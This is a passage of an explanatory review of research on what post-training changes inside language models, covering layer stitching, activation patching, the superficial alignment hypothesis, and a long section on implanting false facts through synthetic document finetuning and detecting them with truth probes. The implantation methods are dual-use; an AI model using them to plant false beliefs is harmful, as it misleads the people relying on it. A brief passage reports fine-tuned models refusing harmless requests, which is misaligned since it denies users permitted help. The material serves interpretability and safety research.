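Most of the changes appeared during supervised fine-tuning in OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and Apertus, which have public checkpoints from each stage of post-training. To find out which layers were responsible, Laubrock used model stitching on OLMo 2 and Apertus, which both have 32 layers. Stitching joins the lower layers of one model to the upper layers of another. It works here without an adapter because the two joined models come from the same pretrained weights.

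The table gives the results of replacing the fine-tuned model's lower layers with those of the base model. The negation tests used 300 pairs, which lowers the highest possible d′ to 4.15.

| Task | Model | Base d′ | Fine-tuned d′ | Lower layers taken from base | Stitched d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authorship, summaries | Apertus | 0.43 | −0.04 | 8 | 0.59 |
| Authorship, summaries | OLMo 2 | −0.12 | −0.50 | 16 | −0.01 |
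| Negation | Apertus | −0.87 | 4.15 | 8 | 4.15 |
| Negation | Apertus | −0.87 | 4.15 | 12 | 1.33 |
| Negation | Apertus | −0.87 | 4.15 | 16 | −0.94 |
| Negation | OLMo 2 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 8 | 3.76 |
| Negation | OLMo 2 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 16 | 0.38 |

The authorship decline depended on early layers. In Apertus, replacing the first eight layers with base layers reversed the decline, even though the 24 layers above were still fine-tuned. In OLMo 2, combining the first six fine-tuned layers with base upper layers produced the decline. The negation repair remained when base layers replaced the first eight layers but disappeared when they replaced the first 16, so the weights it needed were mostly in layers 9 to 16.

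Some stitched models behaved unlike either the base or the fine-tuned model. With eight fine-tuned layers below base layers, Apertus had a d′ of −0.50 on the summaries, worse than both. On a fact-checking task that fine-tuning had barely changed, stitched models performed much like the originals, so stitching doesn't generally damage a model's judgement. But the models were well above chance on that task, and small disturbances matter more when a model can hardly tell the classes apart. The results for the chats were also less clear, because eight fine-tuned layers were not enough to reproduce the change, although 16 were.

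### Patching different parts of the prompt

Lower layers process the whole prompt, including the question, so a change in their weights could affect how the model represents the text, how it processes the question, or both. To separate these effects, Laubrock used activation patching between the base and fine-tuned models at selected positions in the same prompt.

For the textbook summaries, the fine-tuned Apertus had a d′ of −0.04. Copying in the base model's layer-16 activations for the text barely changed it (−0.11). Copying in the activations for the question and answer cue after the text raised it to 0.41, close to the base model's 0.43. Patching in the other direction and patching OLMo 2 gave similar patterns. In both models, the authorship change was at the positions after the text from layer 14 onwards.

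Copying the text activations had no clear effect at any layer in OLMo 2, but in Apertus it transferred between a fifth and two-thirds of the change at several lower layers. The instruction before the text also carried part of the change in both models.

For negated statements, the text itself mattered more. On a set of 100 pairs, the OLMo 2 base model had a d′ of 0.34 and the fine-tuned model 3.09. Copying only the statement's activations from the fine-tuned model at layer 12 raised the base model to 2.59, so this transferred

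$$\frac{2.59-0.34}{3.09-0.34}\approx 82\%$$

of the repair. By layer 20, copying them had no effect, and the repair was at the positions after the statement. Moving the question from before the statement to after it gave the same pattern. The model had therefore changed how it represented a negated sentence even before it read the question. In Apertus and the two Gemma models, copying the statement's activations transferred at most 19–45% of the repair.

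From about the middle of the network onwards, the repair in all four models came from patching the positions after the statement. But attention in lower layers has already moved information from the statement to these positions, so patching them shows where the difference between the models is at that layer and doesn't show where the network computed it.

Laubrock also trained authorship probes on one version of each model and tested them on the other. At the positions of the text, d′ fell by no more than 0.15 on average at any depth. Many of these probes scored at their maximum, which could hide a small change, but the probes for the chats did not, and their largest drop was 0.16. At the position where the model answers, d′ fell by 0.7 to 1.9 on average in the upper third of the network. Some post-trained models also had less authorship information at this position than their base models.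 All the probes were linear, so they can miss information stored in a more complicated form.

The authorship results show that a change can begin in early layers and greatly affect the answers while leaving the representation of the text mostly intact. In the negation results, however, fine-tuning clearly changed how OLMo 2 represented the statements.

### Teaching a readout with 2,000 examples

To test whether training data can determine the direction of the change, Laubrock fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model with LoRA on 20,000 ordinary conversations. Some versions also received about 2,000 judgements of German news articles. These had correct authorship labels, random labels, or labels that called the more formal articles AI-written whoever had written them. Another version judged the topic of the same articles instead. The table gives the average d′ over three training runs:

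| Added judgements | Unseen news articles | Newspaper passages | Textbook summaries | Chats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.30 | −0.06 | −0.12 | 0.04 |
| Correct authorship | 4.28 | 2.18 | 1.39 | −0.58 |
| Random authorship | 0.13 | −0.06 | 0.03 | −0.21 |
| Authorship by formality | 0.11 | −0.35 | 0.32 | −0.29 |
| Topic | 0.04 | −0.19 | −0.03 | 0.04 |

Training on correct labels greatly improved the model's answers about the newspaper passages and textbook summaries, but made its answers about the chats worse than chance. Probes could still recover the authorship of the chats almost as well as before, with a d′ of 1.32 compared with 1.42 in the base model. The model still represented who wrote the chats, but it had learned to answer using cues that indicated the wrong author in chats.

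Laubrock checked this explanation with a probe trained to recognise AI-written news in the base model. Its scores for individual chats correlated at 0.68 with the answers of models trained on correct labels, but at only 0.04 with those of models trained on random labels. Classifiers based on short sequences of words or characters matched the answers less closely, with correlations of 0.32 and 0.43. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have connected the answer to features that the base model already represented.

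The results on chats showed that these models had learned a rule for recognising AI-written news, which partly carried over to other edited prose. A test using only news would have suggested that they had learned to recognise AI writing in general. Such a rule can depend on many subtle features and still fail when the kind of text changes.

The experiment doesn't explain the original decline in authorship judgements. Fine-tuning on ordinary conversations alone left the models close to the base model, unlike OLMo 2's official fine-tuning, which used about 940,000 conversations and changed all the weights.

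### Stronger mechanisms and wrappers

Earlier studies also found that fine-tuning often builds on what a model can already do. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) examines how models keep track of objects. The prompt describes the contents of seven boxes, with sentences such as "The apple is in box F", and the model has to say what one box contains. Llama-7B was right 66% of the time, and two versions fine-tuned on arithmetic were right 82% of the time.

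The researchers identified 72 attention heads in Llama-7B that could do the task on their own as well as the full model. In the fine-tuned versions, the same heads alone reached 72–73% accuracy, better than the whole original model. Some of these heads copy the object's name from the earlier text. When the researchers transferred the outputs of such heads from a fine-tuned version into Llama-7B, its accuracy rose to the fine-tuned level.

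Prakash and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning had strengthened an existing mechanism. A new search in the fine-tuned versions found about 175 heads, including most of the original ones, so fine-tuning had also extended the mechanism. The study covered one task and one base model.

Studies of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken view, give a similar result. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Seven of the ten most important early attention heads and nine of the ten most important late ones were the same in both versions. The strongest early heads had more than twice as much effect after instruction tuning. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) reports that the heads that make models follow misleading hints in multiple-choice questions already exist after pretraining. Swapping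 attention in six middle layers between models from two stages of post-training moved each model's response to suggested answers most of the way towards the other's.

Fine-tuning can also add a small step on top of an existing ability. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (Jain, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) calls this step a wrapper. In one experiment, the researchers started with a small model that could count one letter in a string and fine-tuned it to count another. They could keep the difference between the two counts constant in the training data. If every training string has three more *b*s than *a*s, for example, the model can get the right answer by counting the *a*s and adding three. This method fails on any string where the difference isn't three.

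Removing a few weights or neurons, or training the model a little further, was often enough to restore the original ability. When that ability was only loosely related to the new task, the wrapper was often in the second half of the network. Jain and colleagues worked mainly with artificial tasks and small models, where they knew exactly what the model could do beforehand. Laubrock's authorship results don't fit the idea of a late wrapper, because replacing early layers was enough to reverse the change.

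### When late layers depend on earlier changes

A change in the upper layers may work by itself, or only with the changes that fine-tuning made below. Zhou (2026), in *Same Targets, Different Computation*, tested this by combining lower and upper layers from base and post-trained models in all four possible ways. The measure *Y* is the score of the post-trained model's preferred next token minus the score of the base model's preferred token, before the model converts scores into probabilities. With *B* for base and *D* for post-trained layers, and the lower layers written first, the dependence on earlier changes is

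$$C=\big[Y(D,D)-Y(D,B)\big]-\big[Y(B,D)-Y(B,B)\big]$$

Across five pairs of models, replacing the upper layers with post-trained ones raised *Y* by 0.76 when the lower layers came from the base model and by 2.44 when they came from the post-trained model. The difference, *C*, was 1.68, which means that the effect of the upper layers depended heavily on changes in the lower ones. But in OpenMath2, a version of Llama fine-tuned on mathematics, the upper layers raised *Y* by 3.43 with base lower layers and by 3.28 with fine-tuned ones, so the changes in its upper layers worked just as well without the changes in the lower ones.

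Zhou then fine-tuned two versions of a model to give identical responses in formats such as JSON. One was trained with ordinary instructions and the other with made-up codes such as "::DAX::". *C* was higher with the codes than with ordinary instructions, by 5.56 in one base model and 4.18 in another. This is probably because the base model can already interpret a request for JSON, while the lower layers have to learn what a new code means. The same outputs can therefore depend on different layers if the training prompts differ.

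A companion study, *The Convergence Gap* (Zhou, 2026), points more strongly to the late layers. Instruction-tuned models settled on their next-token prediction later in the network than base models did, and swapping late MLPs changed the settling point more than swapping early or middle ones. This doesn't contradict the stitching results, because the layer at which a prediction settles is separate from whether the prediction is right.

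*KV-Cache Patching* (Loos and Eberle, 2026) separated how a model processes earlier tokens from how it writes new ones. Transformers store information about earlier tokens in a cache, which attention reads as the model writes. Loos and Eberle fine-tuned three models on 12 narrow tasks, then swapped caches between each fine-tuned model and the instruction-tuned model it started from.

When given the fine-tuned model's cache, the unmodified model took on habits such as answering in German or refusing harmless requests. It mostly did not gain new skills, such as turning sentences into structured data, which generally required the fine-tuned weights to be active while the model wrote the answer. Changes in how the model represents the prompt therefore seem to explain habits better than skills. Loos and Eberle used LoRA for their main experiments and found that models relied less on the cache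 after full fine-tuning or training at a higher learning rate.

The largest effects came from system-prompt tokens and the special tokens that mark turns in a conversation. Laubrock's prompts had no such special tokens, but the change still appeared after the text, mostly at the answer cue and the final position. These positions may share the role of indicating what the model should do.

Researchers can also look for concepts that appear only after post-training. A crosscoder learns one dictionary of concepts from the activations of two models and gives each concept a direction in both. If a concept's direction in the base model has length zero, post-training seems to have created the concept. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) shows that the zero can be an artefact of the crosscoder's training, which favours describing activations with few concepts.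 The crosscoder can therefore remove a direction that the base model uses, or miss a concept that the base model represents as a combination of others. Counting the concepts that seem new can then exaggerate how much post-training added.

### What a lower score can mean

When a model seems to have forgotten something, it may no longer represent the information, or it may still represent it but fail to use it in its answers. *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall* (2026) reports that Gemma 3 27B scored 0.88 on a factual recall test as a base model and 0.59 after instruction tuning. The researchers also tested the tuned model with the base model's prompt format, and concluded that the tuned model had forgotten facts.

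Post-training may have changed what the model represents, but a lower score isn't enough to show it. In Laubrock's study, models gave worse answers about authorship even though probes could still recover the information. Probing both versions of Gemma for the same facts would help test this. If the probes worked equally well on both, the problem would more likely be in how the model uses what it represents to answer, and a little training on different questions might bring the missing answers back.

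## How deeply implanted facts are held

When researchers implant a false fact in a model, they know which documents taught it and what the model would have said without them. They usually know neither for other facts. For example, a model almost certainly didn't learn in pretraining that 450°F is the standard temperature for baking a cake, so any later use of that number must come from what the researchers added.

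Slocum and colleagues made the most direct attempt yet to measure depth of integration, by testing the "belief depth" of implanted facts. Their three criteria are generality (whether the model uses the fact in related tasks), robustness (whether the fact survives being challenged) and internal representation (whether the model represents the fact as it does genuine knowledge). "Belief" here describes behaviour and activations, so the tests don't depend on whether a language model can believe things as people do.

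### Twenty-four false facts and three ways to implant them

The 24 false facts fell into four classes based on how strongly they conflicted with what the model already knew.

| Class | Facts | Example | What it conflicts with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science or history |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge |
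| Before the knowledge cutoff | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion protections from the state constitution in 2022 | Reports of a recent event |
| After the knowledge cutoff | 5 | The tariffs that President Trump announced in April 2025 never took effect | Nothing in the training data |

The cake claim is in the egregious class, which was the hardest to implant. Each fact came with a several-paragraph description of a world in which it was true. In the world of the cake claim, professional bakers also use frozen butter and add vinegar to the batter. The descriptions settle questions that a single sentence would leave open, such as whether the year would still have the same length if gravity followed an inverse cube law.

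Slocum and colleagues implanted one fact at a time into Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, using three methods. One was prompting, which leaves the weights unchanged. Claude wrote 20 persuasive system prompts (instructions a model reads before the conversation starts), and the researchers used the most effective one.

The second method, AlphaEdit, changes an MLP matrix *W* in one layer so that the activation for a subject leads to a new answer. It chooses the layer by causal tracing, which Hase and colleagues found to be a poor guide to where edits work. To protect the model's other knowledge, AlphaEdit allows only a change Δ that leaves the matrix's output the same for ordinary text. If the columns of *K*<sub>0</sub> are activations from such text, the condition is

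$$(W+\Delta)K_0 = WK_0, \quad\text{so}\quad \Delta K_0 = 0$$

Suppose *W* is the single row (3, 0), ordinary text produces the activation (1, 0), and a sentence about baking cakes produces (1, 1). Both give an output of 3. Adding Δ = (0, 2) to *W* raises the output for cakes to 5 and leaves the output for ordinary text at 3.

The third method was synthetic document finetuning (SDF). A language model listed types of document that could mention the fact, such as textbooks and news articles, then wrote and revised 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each. Slocum and colleagues mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web pages and trained Llama with LoRA to predict the next token, as in pretraining. They began every synthetic document with the same marker, which they excluded from the loss. Without the marker and the web pages, the models brought up the implanted fact too often in unrelated conversations.

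### Using and defending the wrong temperature

For the cake claim, the main tests looked like this:

| Test | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
| Downstream task | Write code for a smart oven, or build a web page with a baking recipe |
| Causal implication | Advise on heat safety in a commercial bakery, with no baking temperature in the question |
| Fermi estimate (a rough calculation from a chain of assumptions) | Estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment, which depends on how long hot ovens last |
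| Direct challenge | Answer after a system prompt warns that its recent fine-tuning included something false |
| Debate | Defend its answer for four turns against a second model that points out contradictions |

Claude 4 Sonnet judged whether each response better fitted the implanted fact or the real one. SDF and prompting both led models to use the implanted facts in the first three tests, although less reliably for egregious facts in the downstream tasks. AlphaEdit mostly failed. It can replace one short phrase with another, but the implanted facts were whole stories, which the researchers had to split into single-sentence edits. The comparison is therefore better evidence of AlphaEdit's limits with complicated claims than of its performance on the simple edits it was designed for.

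One of the subtle facts was that traders unconsciously prefer prices linked to the Fibonacci sequence. The researchers asked the models to estimate the tuition revenue from graduate programmes that combine psychology and finance. Both the SDF model and the prompted model mentioned the invented effect as a reason for demand, and the AlphaEdit model did not. But the prompted model's estimate was $23 million, almost the same as the AlphaEdit model's $23.4 million. The judge looked for signs of the false claim anywhere in the response, so a high score doesn't always mean that the claim changed the result.

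The direct challenge showed the difference between SDF and prompted models more clearly. After the warning about fine-tuning on false information, the prompted model correctly said that Kansas voters had rejected the abortion amendment. The SDF model still said that it had passed by 52% to 48%. Across the 24 facts, the warning lowered belief slightly in SDF models and substantially in prompted ones.

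In a debate about Kansas, the SDF model answered each objection with details from its training documents, while the prompted model eventually conceded that its story had problems. But the SDF model faced a fairly weak challenge. Its opponent argued mainly that such a narrow result could not have had such immediate legal effects, and never gave the real result.

Stronger evidence had more effect. When Slocum and colleagues simulated a web search that returned a full account of the true facts, belief in the implanted facts fell substantially. But a search that returned the false account also strongly influenced the original model, which had learned the true facts. The drop may therefore reflect how readily models accept documents in their prompt more than how deeply they hold a particular fact.

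More reasoning made almost no difference. Slocum and colleagues implanted six of the facts in Qwen3-32B and had it reason for up to about 1,200 tokens before answering. One response about cakes mentioned that 350°F was common advice but still gave 450°F as the answer. Models switched between the implanted fact and the true one while reasoning in 10% of cases or fewer. The researchers suggest that training for reasoning may not teach models to question what they already treat as true.

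### Belief or role-play

A model could pass many of these tests by playing along. To check this, the researchers told the original model to pretend that a false fact was true. It did well on direct questions but poorly when they also told it to scrutinise its answers. They then used scenarios in which a false answer would cause real harm. For subtle facts and events before the cutoff, the pretending model gave up the false claim much more often than the SDF models did.

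Slocum and colleagues also labelled every synthetic document as false, which weakened belief in egregious facts but had little effect on more plausible ones. When they instead trained the model on conversations with an instruction to pretend, it no longer treated the claim as true once they removed the instruction. They suggest that this training changed how the model plays a role but not its ordinary answers.

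These controls make it unlikely that the models were only pretending to believe the plausible facts, but belief in the egregious ones can depend heavily on the setting. The model given the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, yet identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that role-play and dependence on context remain problems for SDF, and that checking whether an implanted belief is real is about as hard as checking any other belief in a model.

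### Standard and adversarial truth probes

The researchers trained the standard truth probe on layer 35 of the 70-billion-parameter model, using statements that put real things into the right or wrong category, such as calling an airline a company (true) or an artist (false). They then applied the probe to the implanted facts. A fact passed if the probe classified the false version as true and the real version as false.

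Most facts implanted by SDF passed the probe, except the most egregious ones, but so did most facts implanted by prompting. Since prompted models dropped the same facts when challenged, passing the probe is weak evidence of lasting belief. When the prompt included the warning about false fine-tuning, fewer facts passed, and the drop was larger for prompted models. The probe therefore seems to measure, in part, what a model treats as true in its current context.

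A standard probe tests whether implanted facts look true along a direction learned from other statements. An adversarial probe searches for any direction that separates implanted false facts from true statements. For example, suppose activations have two dimensions, and a positive score means "true":

| Statement | Activation (*x*, *y*) | Standard probe: *x* | Adversarial probe: *x* − 2*y* |
|---|---|---|---|
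| Ordinary true | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Ordinary false | (−1, 0) | −1 | −1 |
| Implanted false | (1, 1) | 1 | −1 |

The standard probe classifies the implanted falsehood as true, while the adversarial probe classifies it as false. But *y* might only mark statements that the model learned from synthetic documents, regardless of their truth, so Slocum and colleagues also implanted true facts in the same way. If those facts were at (1, 1) too, the adversarial probe would wrongly classify them as false, and no linear probe could separate them from the implanted falsehoods. A probe that does separate them must use some difference other than whether the model learned the statements from synthetic documents.

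For this test, the researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 true facts that they had not implanted. They trained each probe on layer 15 activations for 59 of the 60 topics and tested it on the remaining one. The probes caught most of the false facts, but missed all those about events after the knowledge cutoff and three of the five about events before it. When the researchers left out the implanted true facts, the probes caught more of the false facts about events before the cutoff, probably because they could now use traces of synthetic training.

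The three events before the cutoff are better evidence than the later ones that SDF can replace something the model had learned with a claim that looks like ordinary knowledge. The model had no earlier knowledge to contradict the events after the cutoff, so there may have been nothing inside it to mark them as false.

A model may still believe an implanted fact even if a probe can distinguish that fact from genuine knowledge. The researchers examined one adversarial probe with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into many features, each active in only a few texts. The probe relied partly on features for false claims and impossible scenarios, but also on features for what is normal or conventional. The synthetic documents used words of surprise much more often than ordinary web pages. A model might therefore represent a claim as surprising and still treat it as true, as people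 do with many real discoveries. The implanted true facts may not fully control for this, because documents about true facts have less reason to present them as surprising.

### Document diversity and consistency

Training on varied documents did more than anything else to make models apply an implanted fact beyond direct questions. Slocum and colleagues generated 40,000 documents each time but varied the number of prompts used. At one extreme, every document paraphrased the same description. Models trained on these paraphrases did about as well on direct questions as models trained on varied documents, but much worse on downstream tasks, causal implications and Fermi estimates.

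Consistency also mattered. The researchers started with poor documents, some of which contradicted the fact or barely mentioned it, and had Claude revise them in different ways. Removing contradictions and stating the fact more clearly helped a lot. Making the documents more realistic helped much less, and it made no difference whether the people and institutions in them were famous, invented or missing.

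Belief usually appeared after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or roughly 1 million to 5 million tokens. Egregious facts needed more. One was that programmers widely use an "ignore below" comment that most code reviewers obey. Belief in this claim fell from 80% to 50% when the researchers trained on 2,000 documents repeatedly instead of 40,000 different ones, for the same number of steps. SDF also worked better when the original model assigned a higher probability to the false answer to a multiple-choice question. This probability explained almost 60% of the variation on most measures.

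The change to the weights needed to implant a fact can be very small. A rank-1 LoRA correction, the smallest possible, worked poorly after one pass through the documents but implanted facts strongly after ten. This is another reason not to judge how deeply a model has learned something by how much its weights changed.

SDF also seems to teach models something more general than a response to particular English phrases. Although all the training documents were in English, belief was just as high when the questions were in Spanish, Russian, Arabic or Korean. Surrounding a question with as many as ten distracting clauses made no difference either.

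A model can also use a fact too widely. One model was trained on a false story about the approval of a drug for the nerve disease ALS. When the training data lacked the marker and the web pages, models like this one sometimes mentioned the drug in answers about careers in healthcare policy. People who know a fact well don't usually bring it up whenever they can, so some apparent generality may only be a tendency to mention the training topic. Even with both precautions, SDF models mentioned the topic somewhat more than the original model did. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* reports that using fewer documents or adding more unrelated text reduced the traces of the topic in the activations, but also affected how strongly the model favored the false fact.

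### When a fact doesn't spread

Other studies found that implanted facts generalized less. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* used truth probes on the middle layer of two smaller Llama models. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the probe's score, read as the probability that a statement is true, rose from 0.09 to 0.47 for the implanted claims about cakes. For related statements that the claims should have made more likely, the score hardly changed, from 0.47 to 0.45. In the 3-billion-parameter model, scores for the related statements rose by 0.27, but scores for some unrelated statements, which should have stayed the same, also rose.

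The related statements may have been too loosely connected to the facts. For a newly discovered dwarf planet, one statement was that schools had updated their science curricula, and a sensible reader who learned of the planet might not change their mind about that either. There were also only 20 such statements for each fact, and they tested the probe's readings, not whether the model used the fact in a task.

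The study also found that training on false facts made the probe worse at separating true statements from false ones. In the larger model, the gap between the probe's average scores for plainly true and plainly false statements fell from 0.88 to 0.78 after training on false facts about cakes. Training on ordinary conversations barely changed the gap, but training on mathematics problems reduced it to 0.75, so false content is not the only possible cause. A lower score for one true statement may partly reflect this general narrowing of the gap.

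*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* trained models on synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and unnecessary medical diagnoses. The documents changed the sentiment of the models' answers to direct questions, but not to loosely related ones, and didn't change behaviour on downstream tasks. Fine-tuning on liberal or conservative conversations did influence a downstream task. Opinions on broad subjects may be harder to implant through documents than a specific fact, such as an oven temperature that the model can put straight into a recipe.

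### Facts supplied in the prompt

SDF needs a new training run for every fact. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger tried to train one model to treat any fact in a marked part of its prompt as something it already knew. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about many false facts, putting the relevant fact before each document, and tested it on new facts. A response counted as belief only if the model acted on the fact without mentioning that the prompt had supplied it.

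On simple questions, this belief rate was 9% for the original model, 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000. The model also used new facts in causal questions and Fermi estimates almost as often as models trained by SDF on the same facts. The exception was facts about events after the knowledge cutoff, which had been among the easiest to implant by SDF. The model had no other information about these events, so it tended to attribute them to the prompt.

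In the repeated push-back test, a user asked the model to reconsider and then said that authoritative sources stated the opposite. The trained model still affirmed the fact after both challenges in 47% of conversations, compared with 0.6% for the original model. Further training with reinforcement learning raised this to 55%, still below the rate for SDF on each fact. The definition of belief included not mentioning the prompt, and the reinforcement learning also rewarded this, so the higher score may partly reflect training for the test.

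The implanted facts looked more deeply held in internal measurements. Sutradhar and Roger used a Jacobian lens, a refinement of the logit lens that estimates how an activation affects the model's final output. At each layer, they counted words such as "false" and "mistaken" among the lens's ten highest-ranked words. Just after a false fact in the prompt, the count averaged 0.534 across layers 16 to 28 in the original model and 0.013 in the trained model. For true facts, the trained model's count was 0.010.

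By this measure, the trained model treated false and true facts almost identically, yet it gave up the false ones in about half of the conversations where it met pushback. Before reinforcement learning, the count didn't predict which facts the model would keep (correlation 0.03). Training also reduced the count for false statements outside the marked part of the prompt, from 1.74 to between 0.31 and 0.34. A low count could therefore partly mean that the model had become less likely to register falsehood in general.

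### How far to trust a belief-depth score

SDF may also make models more credulous in general. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether various things were real, including invented ones such as the mineral "orrenite". The original model gave the invented things an average probability of 0.008 of being real, which rose to 0.343 after SDF on a single false fact. How firmly these models hold an implanted fact might partly reflect this credulity, rather than a close connection between the fact and their other knowledge.

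The scoring can also exaggerate belief, because Slocum and colleagues left out responses that the judge considered ambiguous. If 30 of 100 responses favour the false fact, 10 favour the real one and 60 are unclear, the reported belief rate is 30 out of 40, or 75%. On open questions about events after the cutoff, the original model declined to answer about half the time and the fine-tuned models about 20% of the time, so the reported rates compare different sets of answers.

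A language model judged what counted as believing a claim. Under its instructions for causal implications, a response that never mentioned the false fact usually counted as agreement with the truth. This makes it harder to score highly by giving generic advice, but a model that had learned the fact could still lose points for not mentioning it.

Slocum and colleagues developed their method on Llama 3 70B, which also scored highest. Other model families usually did about as well at similar sizes, although some scores for Gemma and Qwen were around 20% lower. Larger models held the implanted facts at least as firmly as smaller ones.

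The tests covered isolated facts, but learning a domain involves many facts and procedures that depend on one another. A model could firmly hold a wrong baking temperature and use it in a bakery's budget without having learned how heat changes a batter.

Belief depth also doesn't identify the layers responsible. The probe on the 70-billion-parameter model used layer 35 of 80, so it can't show which of the first 35 layers changed or detect changes in the 45 above. The researchers didn't restore or replace individual layers of the fine-tuned models, so the same score could come from changes in a few layers or in nearly all of them.

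## How little information it takes to produce or undo a behaviour

Researchers can also judge how superficial a behaviour is without examining a network's layers. If it takes very little information to add a behaviour to a pretrained model, the model probably learned little from the added training. If a small amount of further training removes the behaviour, the original training probably didn't establish it firmly. Neither test directly measures how much the model has learned about the subject the behaviour draws on.

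### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed in *LIMA* that a model learns almost all of its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that post-training teaches it which formats to use when answering people. If so, a small set of examples should be enough to turn a pretrained model into a good assistant.

"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" fine-tuned a Llama model with 65 billion parameters on 1,000 prompts paired with responses, about 750,000 tokens. The prompts covered many subjects, but the responses all had the style of a helpful assistant. On 300 new prompts, crowd workers rated the model's answers at least as good as GPT-4's 43% of the time, and at least as good as those of Google's Bard 58% of the time. They also tended to prefer its answers to those of a version of the same Llama model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples.

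People comparing two answers may respond mainly to style, though. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3 8B on the 1,000 LIMA examples and another on 1,000 GSM8K mathematics problems. The LIMA copy solved 14.7% of new GSM8K problems and the mathematics copy solved 46.5%. But GPT-4o, judging the answers with the prompt from the LIMA study, preferred the LIMA copy's answers on 84.4% of the problems and the mathematics copy's on 0.24%.

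Their main objection to the hypothesis is that scores keep rising with more examples. Across mathematics, coding, instruction following and questions that combine several facts, performance *P* rose with the number of examples *D* roughly as

$$P \propto D^{1/b}$$

where *b* depends on the model and task. If *b* were 4, for example, 16 times as many examples would double the score. In mathematics, formatting errors had mostly stopped falling after 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling up to the full set of 7,500.

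This is good evidence that a few examples don't bring out everything a model can do. It is weaker evidence that the later examples taught new abilities, because they could also have made an existing ability more reliable, as one of the study's own results suggests. Raghavendra and colleagues asked the model about 100 news events from after its knowledge cutoff. Training on questions that combine several facts raised its accuracy on direct questions from 8% to 32%. The training contained no information about these events, so the model must have learned to make better use of what it already knew, or to guess better.

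*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that the type of training doesn't determine whether a capability is created or elicited. Supervised fine-tuning can teach behaviour that a model would not have produced alone, and reinforcement learning may only make existing behaviour more common.

### The shortest program that reaches a score

Part of the dispute comes from the vagueness of words such as "knowledge". Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replaced them with a quantity. The complexity of a task *T* at a target score *δ* is the length of the shortest program that reaches the score:

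$$C(T_\delta)=\min_P\{\text{length}(P) : \text{score}(P)\ge\delta\}$$

A second quantity, *C*(*T*<sub>δ</sub> | *θ*), is the length of the shortest program that reaches the score with access to a model whose weights *θ* don't count towards that length. The difference between the two quantities is the information the model contains about the task. In these terms, the hypothesis is that many tasks need a long program without a pretrained model but only a short one with it.

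The researchers built programs that contained a prompt, training examples with the code to fine-tune the model on them, or ready-made additional weights, such as a LoRA correction. They compressed any text using the model's predictions, so that a token with probability *p* takes −log<sub>2</sub> *p* bits. A token with a probability of 1/2 takes 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1/1,024 takes 10. Text that the model predicts well therefore adds little to a program's length.

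On GSM8K, the three pretrained models tested scored between 2.6% and 29.6% without adaptation. A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes, the size of a short paragraph of plain text) raised Olmo3-32B to 72.2%. The code for running a model with a prompt takes 3,704 bits, so if this program used a prompt, as the shortest ones generally did, its examples took only about 650 bits. A program of about 151 kilobytes reached 78.4%, and much longer programs did not substantially improve on that.

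These lengths are only upper bounds on the complexity, because a shorter program might exist. No general method can check every shorter program to rule this out, partly because some programs never finish and no test can identify all of them. The researchers also had no good way to estimate the complexity of a task without a model, so they couldn't calculate how much information a model contains about it.

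The program's length also leaves out the work of finding it. For GSM8K, the researchers trained the additional weights on 395,000 examples, but the length includes only the weights.

### Random, pretrained and post-trained models

With random weights, Olmo3-7B never scored above 1.1% on GSM8K with any program tested. The pretrained version reached 67.6%, but only with a program of about 5 million bits. After post-training, extending the program beyond about 10,000 bits made little difference to the score. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions such as "use only lowercase", the best score was 26.6% with random weights. The pretrained version reached 68.5% with a program of about 25 million bits.

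Vergara-Browne and colleagues conclude that pretraining makes high scores possible and post-training makes them easy to reach. But the post-training data for these models included training material for both GSM8K and IFEval. The post-trained models may therefore need only short programs because post-training had already covered much of what a longer program would contain.

The bounds can also be very loose. For SmolLM3, a smaller model with 3 billion parameters, the best pretrained score on GSM8K needed about 50 billion bits, roughly the size of a complete new set of 16-bit weights. The compressed training data for the task is only about 30 million bits, so a program more than a thousand times shorter could in principle produce the same weights by storing the data and repeating the fine-tuning.

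### Cheap elicitation and deep knowledge

A short program, such as the three-word instruction "Answer in German", can bring out something that took an enormous amount of training to learn. The instruction works only on a model that has learned German. When it works, it shows that the model needed little extra information to switch languages, but not how well the model knows German. The same instruction could produce a fluent first sentence from a model with a broad command of the grammar and from one that had memorised a phrase book.

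A short addition isn't necessarily shallow either. The claim that cakes bake at 450°F fits in one sentence, but a model that has integrated it will also change its advice on oven safety and its estimate of a bakery's costs. A prompt containing that sentence would be a very short program for answering direct questions about cakes. In the experiments by Slocum and colleagues, though, prompted models gave up implanted claims much more easily when challenged than models trained on documents did. The measured complexity therefore depends on whether the test includes only direct questions or also challenges to the claim.

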